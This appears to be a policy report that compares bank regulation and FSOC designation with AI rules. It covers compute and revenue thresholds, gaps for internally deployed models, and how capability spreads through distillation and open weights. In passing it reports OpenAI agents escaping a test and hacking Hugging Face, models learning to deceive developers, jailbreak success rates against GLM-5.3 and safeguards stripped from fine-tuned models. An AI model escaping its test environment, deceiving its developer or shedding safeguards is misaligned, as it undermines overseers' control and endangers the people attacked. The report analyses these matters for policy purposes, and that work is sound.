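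Silicon Valley Bank was below the threshold Congress had set for systemically important banks, but when it failed in March 2023, the government declared the failure a risk to the whole financial system to justify guaranteeing all of its deposits. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On March 9, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for roughly another $100 billion for the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

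How much the 2018 change contributed is still disputed. In April 2023 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, published an internal review that blamed the bank's managers first. But he found that the lighter rules had lowered standards, and that a shift in policy had made supervisors slower to demand changes. The review estimated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. It would also have faced the Federal Reserve's stress tests sooner.

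Defenders of the change point out that Congress had left the Federal Reserve free to be stricter with a bank of this size. Supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems, and 31 supervisory findings were still open when it failed. The Federal Reserve's main stress test for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would not have revealed the danger from rising rates. An extra 9% of liquid assets would not have covered withdrawals of more than $140 billion in two days.

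Both accounts can be partly right. Stricter liquidity rules could not have stopped the run once it had begun, but they might have made the bank's managers deal with the problem months earlier. Supervisors would still have had to enforce the rules, and their record on the 31 findings gives little reason to think they would have done so quickly. FSOC had warned about interest-rate risk in a box on page 38 of its 2022 annual report, but the agencies took no public action until the failures.

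The bank agencies then moved to treat banks with more than $100 billion in assets more like the largest ones, according to Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023). By September 2026, they were instead reporting to FSOC on efforts to simplify supervision. A size threshold is harder to challenge in court than a designation, because regulators do not have to prove anything about a particular firm. But it is no safer from politics, since one vote in Congress released dozens of banks from the stricter rules.

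### For and against singling out firms

Insurers and fund managers have opposed designation from the start, and they now have an ally in Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC. He says companies see designation as an "existential threat" in a December 2025 statement, *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), and cites GE's decision to sell its finance arm as an example of the harm. In his view, designation gives a company a second regulator that does not understand its business. The Federal Reserve's main tool is capital rules, which he thinks make no sense for a fund manager that invests other people's money. Another complaint is that designation is unfair, because a named insurer must bear costs that rivals selling the same policies escape. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the latest proposal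 in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Federal Reserve adapt its rules to each company, so a named insurer did not have to face a bank's capital requirements. The Federal Reserve struggled to write suitable rules, but that is more a failure of execution than a flaw in the idea of naming firms. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve had to support money market funds, which the SEC regulates through rules on their activities. This weakens Atkins's argument that regulators have dealt with nonbank risks since 2016 without naming any firms.

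Three law professors, Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz, made the opposing case in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argue that regulators have wrongly come to treat rules on firms and rules on activities as substitutes, when each deals with dangers that the other misses. Suppose a company has 12 units of capital and three lines of business, each of which would lose 5 in a severe recession. A regulator who looked at any one line would see no reason to worry, but together the three would lose 15 and the company would fail. Rules on firms can miss dangers too. If a hundred small funds all held the same bond and would all sell it in a panic, none would be large enough to name as systemically important, so only a rule on the activity would help.

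Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz think that relying on activity rules alone is especially risky in the United States, where many agencies share financial regulation. An activity that crosses from insurance into securities may fall to several regulators, or to none. FSOC cannot fill the gap itself because it can only recommend rules on activities, and it has used its formal power to do so only once, in 2012, for money market funds. The Congressional Research Service finds that agencies have adopted almost no activity rules aimed at systemic risk since 2019, when FSOC first made them its priority. So "activities first" has mostly produced neither activity rules nor rules for individual firms, though this does not prove that the approach is wrong.

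### Why the list emptied

All four companies on the nonbank list eventually left it, but for different reasons, so their exits don't show that lawsuits and politics will empty any list of named firms. Only MetLife left because of a lawsuit. FSOC voted unanimously to release GE Capital under the same administration that had named it. Politics explains the AIG and Prudential releases better, since the council had new members by then who preferred rules on activities. It also explains why nobody revived the MetLife case.

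The list was fragile partly because it had only four companies on it, so each could complain that it had been singled out. Investment banks had been at the centre of the crisis, but three of the four companies were insurers. This let the insurance industry present designation as a federal takeover of a business that the states regulate. FSOC had also considered designating large fund managers, but dropped the idea after opposition from the fund industry and, reportedly, the SEC.

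Another FSOC list, created in 2012, still included all eight of its original members in November 2025. They are payment and clearing systems, which move money between banks or stand between buyers and sellers of securities. Most of the new requirements resembled rules these firms already followed, and they kept their existing regulators. In return, they gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. They also had fewer ways to get off the list, since the law does not require a regular review of their status and does not let them go to court if an appeal fails. So a list of named firms can last if being on it brings benefits and the rules suit the business.

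### Safer firms, or the same business elsewhere?

If the migration argument is right, firms under pressure will move risky activity out of sight. GE Capital instead told regulators its plans and reduced its risk in public. Steven Mnuchin, Treasury Secretary in the first Trump administration, overstated the effect of designation when he said in 2019 that it had "encouraged all these companies to de-risk". Prudential grew, and AIG had been selling businesses since its rescue, well before FSOC named it. MetLife fits his claim better. In January 2016, before the court ruled, it announced that it would separate much of its US retail business, citing the stricter rules it expected as one reason.

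The four companies were huge and published their accounts, so none of them could easily have hidden anything. The firms with the most to gain from avoiding regulators' attention are those that regulators have not yet named, and these four cases cannot show how those firms behave.

GE Capital's loans also remained in the financial system after it sold them. FSOC assessed only what was left of the company and had no duty to assess the buyers. Some of the business went to Wells Fargo, which was already under close bank supervision. But Antares, which lends to medium-sized companies, was sold to Canada's national pension fund manager in 2015 and became one of the larger firms in private credit. This counts as migration, since the oversight was at least part of the reason for the sale. The sale may also have made the system safer, because GE Capital had depended on commercial paper that investors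 could refuse to renew, and a pension fund cannot suffer that kind of run.

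## Which AI developers do current rules cover, and which do they leave out?

Like the asset threshold for banks, AI laws mostly use fixed numbers to determine which developers they cover. Officials don't have to argue that a particular company is dangerous, as FSOC does when it designates one. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Probably ten companies at most meet both conditions. These duties don't apply to developers with smaller training runs or to most firms that modify someone else's model. Covered companies also have to disclose much less about models they keep for themselves than about models they release.

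### The laws and bills of December 2026

| Rule | Status | What brings a developer in | What brings heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same, for models with some connection to New York | The same |
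| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress since July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, adjustable by rule | The developer's size, in tiers |

The EU's training-compute threshold is one-tenth of the American ones. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls into the EU's strictest tier but is too small to be covered by California's law.

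SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the law's threshold (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). Every such developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they check whether a model could cause a catastrophe, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage (National Law Review).

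This differs from a bank examination because the company writes its own framework and the law gives no official the power to make it hold back a model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting the government check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide which companies to cover as it puts the law into practice.

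New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found the two nearly identical, with a few differences. Developers must report a serious incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, or to either within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York also makes large developers register with an office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. California has no register, so it has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

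The EU AI Act covers far more developers than California's law. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so this tier probably covers a dozen or more developers.

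A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the strict tier. The Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold to that tier because of its abilities or number of users. This power is the closest thing in these laws to FSOC's power to designate companies, though it applies to individual models.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Lawmakers introduced dozens of AI bills in July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party, was the most important for frontier developers. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the Commerce Department. The largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors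 to assess them continuously, which would go further than either state law. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

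### The case for regulating companies

The American laws and bills all use the amount of computing that went into training a single model as the starting point for deciding which developers to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the starting point should be the company instead.

Some critics' main objection to compute triggers is that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Models like these also do better when they have more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together as one system without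 any of them coming near the threshold.

Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on its final training run, 2 × 10^25 to generate practice data for that run, and 1 × 10^25 on an attempt that failed. The developer is below the 10^26 threshold if the law counts only the final run, but above it, at 1.2 × 10^26, if the law counts all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such ambiguities to stay just under the threshold, and regulators to waste scarce expertise on checking the counts.

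A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, such as a tendency to deceive its developer. But there is no agreed way to measure such abilities, and companies would have good reason not to look for them if finding one brought new rules. Governments could then learn less about these dangers, since they rely on the companies for most of what they know.

Ball and Ramakrishnan like use-based rules even less. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. A small firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such rules would burden a huge number of businesses. They would also do little about a model that had learned during training to deceive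 people, because its users could hardly detect the problem and might be deceived themselves.

The case for regulating AI developers rather than individual models rests partly on a comparison with finance. A bank's products can become riskier overnight if its internal controls fail, whereas a batch of pills that has left the factory does not become more dangerous when the manufacturer's management gets worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Some of the worst dangers they describe, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system, do not come from any one model.

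A sample trigger in one proposal would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal's estimate is that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. A spending trigger would spare small companies, and legislators would rarely need to revise it, because the list of firms that can spend this much changes more slowly than the models do. Another option in the proposal is a mixed trigger, which would cover all of a company's activities once it had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

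A developer could try to avoid regulation by splitting itself up. If it spends $1.8 billion a year, it could divide into two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each, and both would fall below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat such companies as one, including the common control tests of bank regulation and "veil piercing", in which courts disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. They also expect evasion to be obvious because there are so few firms.

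This answer seems right for sham subsidiaries, but the history of shadow banking gives two reasons for caution. Legal tools work only if the authorities are willing to use them, and in 2004 American bank supervisors chose to exempt conduits that they could have treated as part of the bank. Control tests also don't cover independent firms, such as the hedge funds and private equity firms that took over leveraged lending after 2013, which no bank controlled.

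Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an independent developer behind the frontier might also become dangerous. If models well behind the leaders could help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the largest companies would not be enough, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" to that problem. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms made such models, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable. Limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail anyway without cooperation between countries. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models.

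California's legislators knowingly left the same gap. In SB 53, they acknowledged that smaller systems may be dangerous and recommended further legislation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Four invented developers

The triggers differ most for developers that are neither very large nor very small. Suppose that four developers all supply models in California, New York and the EU:

- A large laboratory has $20 billion of revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI research and development, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
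- A startup has $30 million of revenue, spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money a year, and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.
- A foreign company has $300 million of revenue, spends $400 million a year, and publishes an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.
- A small firm with $5 million of revenue downloads the foreign company's model and retrains it with another 10^24 operations.

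| Developer | California and New York | EU | FRONTIER Act, if passed | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Full duties | Strictest tier | Covered, probably in the top tier | Covered |
| Startup | Lighter duties | Strictest tier | Covered, with duties that depend on its size | Covered |
| Foreign open-weight publisher | Not covered | Strictest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
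| Firm that modifies the model | Not covered | Not covered as a model provider | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the state laws, the startup can train a model half as large as the big laboratory's without publishing a safety framework. But the danger of a new model depends more on what the company can afford to build than on its revenue. The spending trigger handles this case better, because a company could spend a billion dollars a year for several years before its annual revenue reached $500 million.

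The American rules do not cover the foreign publisher because its model is too small. According to JD Supra, SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, so it could cover the publisher if its model were larger. But a penalty could be hard to collect from a company with no American offices, and it would not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The EU exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork, but not those in the strict tier.

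Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model counts as the provider of the modified model only if its changes took more than a third of the computing used for the original. In this example, a third is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and the small firm used 10^24, or 2% of the original. The firm falls below every trigger in the table, even if its only change was to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

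It would be less clear whether California's law applies if training the original model had taken more than 10^26 operations. The law counts the operations used in later modifications together with those used in the original training, so a court might have to decide whether someone who modifies a frontier model has trained one.

### Leading models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This undermines every trigger set at that level. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who attributed the lower computing use to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The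 figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10^26.

Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at around 10^27 operations. He was arguing that a proposed threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He could be right about the very largest models, but a legislator who took 10^27 as typical would wrongly expect a 10^26 threshold to cover the whole frontier.

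Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations last year and a better one with 8 × 10^25 this year. Under California's SB 53, the older model makes the company a frontier developer. The newer one falls below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, so the company can release it without the report that the law requires for frontier models. If the company had never trained the older model, the law would not cover it at all, however large its revenue, because the $500 million revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed 10^26.

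The disclosure does not affect Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, because a company that spends $5 billion a year meets it whether its best model took 10^25 operations to train or 10^27. Falling training costs could in time let a company reach the frontier on less than $1 billion, but a single training run is only part of what a developer spends. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, still regards computing as essential to AI research, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

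In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had already exposed a gap in the California law when they broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 trigger. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. The trigger may not be the only reason the hack wasn't covered, because most of the law's categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

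Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The proposal concerns large developers, so whether Sacks's worry about small ones applies depends on how a law would define "large". A lower threshold would cover the models that the disclosure describes, but it would need to be lowered again if algorithms keep improving.

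Other technical measures have similar weaknesses. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied with figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet. Their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because later stages of training had improved them. A limit on the first stage alone could therefore lead to regulatory arbitrage within a single company. Kaplan warned that it could encourage developers to do more of the later training, which carries its own risks.

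### Models that never leave the company

The strictest rules can apply to a company but largely fail to cover its most capable model. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three models, dated August, September and November, that it had not released. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Developers use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and help design the next generation. According to Kwon and Casper, internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to company systems. They describe three ways in which rules written with released models in mind can fail to cover internal ones.

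The first gap is unclear scope. Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report is due only on release. Large developers must also assess the dangers of internal use before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. If 50 engineers rely on a model every day for a month, the company could plausibly decide that this is extensive use or that it isn't. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had a wider gap. Its ban on deploying models without following the rules would have applied only once a model left the developer's custody.

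EU law is also ambiguous about internal models. It refers to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, which seems to leave out internal ones. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still count once a company builds them into a working system for its own use. Even so, the company must report a model's abilities in detail only when it puts the model on the market. Until then, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

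Timing creates the second gap. A released product usually has versions, so there is an obvious time to test each one, but an internal model can change every day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do far more than the assessment covered. But the company decides what counts as a substantial change, and each day's change may look trivial. Large developers must send California and New York a quarterly summary of internal risks, but the summary may describe a model that has since changed.

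The third gap is in what regulators can find out. Only the company sees an internal model, so customers, researchers and journalists can't examine it as they would a released one. The quarterly summaries don't include the test results, and neither state law provides for anyone independent to check them. Regulators may have the power to demand more, but they need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. New York's register will list the companies to ask, but not their models. California protects employees who report dangers, which helps if an employee notices a problem and is willing to risk reporting it.

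Anthropic, itself an AI developer, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, but this is voluntary, and other developers don't have to do the same.

The closest parallel in banking is the conduit, a shell company that let a bank keep most of the risk of its loans while holding little or no capital against them. With both conduits and AI models, the activity stays with a firm that regulators already oversee, but a definition puts part of it under lighter rules. For conduits, the rules distinguished credit guarantees from liquidity guarantees, and for AI models they distinguish release from internal use. Neither distinction matches the danger very well, since a conduit's losses came back to the bank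 behind it, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

Conduits were easier for regulators to see than internal AI models are, because conduits sold their debt to outside investors. American supervisors knew about them and chose to exempt them. An internal model has no outside investors, so a regulator may lack both the information and a clear rule to apply. Spain and Portugal made banks hold full capital against conduits, and a legislature could similarly apply the duties for released models to internal ones. But it would first have to decide when an experiment becomes a working system, which is harder than adding up a conduit's loans.

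The motives also differ. Banks set up conduits so they could hold less capital, while AI developers would use their best models internally under any rules, because those models speed up their research. The present gap is therefore poor evidence that regulation has changed what developers do. But if releasing a model became much more expensive than using it internally, a developer might hold back its best model.

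## How could risky AI development reach less visible developers?

Developers outside the small group of leading AI companies can do much of what those companies do, usually a few months later and mostly by using open-weight models. The companies that publish the best open-weight models are well known, but the people who download and alter them are much harder to observe. Most of this spread would probably happen even if nobody oversaw the leading companies, so it counts as diffusion rather than migration away from oversight.

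Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), is an early account of the problem and the source of the SHADOW list of routes around controls on computing power. Kembery argues that AI rules assume powerful models need huge data centres, which officials can find and count. A dangerous model could stay hidden if it took too little computing power for the rules to apply, or if its developer failed to report it or was in a country with other rules. Much of this was a forecast in July 2024. Since then, training has become cheaper and open-weight models have stayed close behind the leading models, but distributing training across many small owners' computers still seems to matter little.

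### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard takes less computing every year, because researchers keep improving their methods. A developer that can't afford to match today's best model may be able to match it next year. Kembery cited an estimate that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the factor at about six.

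They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then assumed that:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures how good the training methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less computing. With the central estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that is about 6 times less.

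Suppose training a model with a given capability takes 10^26 operations now, and that number falls by a factor of six each year. It would be about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and would drop below 10^25, the EU's threshold, after about 15 months.

This assumes that the factor is six and stays constant. Other values from the same research give very different answers.

| Yearly reduction in computing | Where the figure comes from | Operations needed after one year | Months until below 10^25 |
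|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no reduction) | Low end of the range | 10^26 | Never |
| 4× | Llama 2 models | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 |
| 6× | Central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 models | 5 × 10^24 | 9 |
| 50× | High end of the range | 2 × 10^24 | 7 |

The range is wide because Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is far from the other two. They also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check. If the easy improvements run out, 15 months is too short.

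Most followers would probably need longer than the central estimate. That estimate is based on the best models of each period, whose makers keep some of their methods secret. It also covers only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it.

A developer that takes this route gets a model about as capable as the leaders' models of a year or so earlier. The cloud company that rents out the chips is best placed to notice the training, but a smaller job looks more like any other large customer's work. backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, which would make better algorithms public and assumes that authorities are monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which makes that assumption harder to rely on.

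### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer needs access to the stronger model, but can avoid much of the computing and data that model required. Microsoft's Phi models, an early example in Kembery's dissertation, were trained partly on textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5, and matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Kembery describes a "slipstream effect", in which better frontier models also improve the smaller models behind them. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so a follower that uses distillation might need even less computing than they estimated.

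Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible, since a distilled model can't learn from answers that its teacher model refuses to give. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own design work.

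Anthropic has since strengthened its defences against distillation, and three US security agencies have also acted against the practice. Moonshot still released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) presents this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. If K3 gained anything from distillation, K3.1 Pro would have inherited it.

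The company that runs the stronger model has the best chance of noticing distillation, because it receives the requests. It may still struggle to tell a competitor from an ordinary heavy user, and a regulator will usually know only what the company reports.

### Open-weight models that others alter

Someone who alters an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for the expensive part of its development. They need a copy of the model, some data and enough hardware to run it. The hardware can still be a serious obstacle for large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 3 terabytes at one byte each, so it needs many specialised chips, although smaller models can run on a laptop.

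The altered model can be nearly as capable as the original, and its new owner can remove the safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

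Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. But Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

The makers of these models are easy to find. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and Moonshot are prominent companies, and Amazon released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1. But once they publish a model, they can't withdraw it, ban a user, or monitor copies on private computers. Download sites such as Hugging Face could observe more than anyone else, at least at the start. Kembery's dissertation describes one case in which people downloaded GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, nearly 1,500 times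 before it was taken down.

### Training spread across many computers

A developer could also combine chips from many owners instead of renting one large data centre. This requires willing owners and training methods that work over slow connections. In 2024 Akash, a marketplace for computing power from many owners, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might have owned 5,400. By then, Google DeepMind researchers had shown that they could split training into separate parts and match the performance of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

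This kind of training would be the hardest for authorities to observe. Kembery doubts that the marketplaces would check their customers' identities as large cloud companies can, and notes that stopping one such project might mean acting against 256 participants. The possibility deserves attention, but the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from established companies, not from such networks.

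### Development in another country

A foreign developer needs the same chips, money and staff as a domestic one, but it can produce a much more capable model than a small firm working alone. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world.

A developer's own government may know a great deal about it, but foreign regulators can test the published model and have little power to inspect the company. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated it after its January 2025 launch, and Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people there could still download the model. EU law covers such companies, but it is hard to enforce once copies of the model are on many sites.

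In CEPS's pessimistic scenario, written in June 2026, an open model equal to Anthropic's Mythos would appear within 18 months. GLM-5.3 came close within about three months, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

An American company that moved its training abroad because of a new law would be a clear case of migration. Moonshot and Z.ai are not examples of this, because they built their businesses in China and did not leave the United States to avoid its rules.

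### How far behind are open-weight models?

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. Raschka measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score on a general index. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the gap in October was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

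In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two other cybersecurity estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One comes from 70 short tasks, and the other from long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
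| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

Some of the differences reflect real gaps in skill. A model may know how to carry out each step of an attack but lose track of a plan that takes hours. But AISI treats its longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

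The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Epoch AI measured the cybersecurity gap before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, so a newer measurement might be smaller. The gap grows each day that no new open model is released. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when people could first download it and 93 days behind a month later.

The estimates also depend on which closed models they include. Raschka counts only publicly available ones, while Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison includes Mythos Preview. Neither counts models that companies keep entirely to themselves, so the gap to the most capable models in existence is probably larger than any figure in the table.

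Public benchmarks can also make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for them. An earlier analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on private ones whose questions developers could not see.

Open models do not seem to be steadily catching up in general ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. Even a constant gap is still a concern if the leading models improve quickly, because the model that anyone can download next spring may be about as capable as this winter's best public model.

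### What holds followers back

Followers stay behind partly because they have fewer chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and the US has restricted their sale to China since 2022. A few large cloud companies rent out much of the rest of the world's supply. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a follower that only keeps the chips it has will fall further behind. Better methods reduce its costs, but the leaders can combine better methods with more chips.

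Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this concentration might not last. If progress came from new methods instead of ever larger training runs, many more companies might produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer assume they knew them all. This has happened only in part. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the top models on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026 still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

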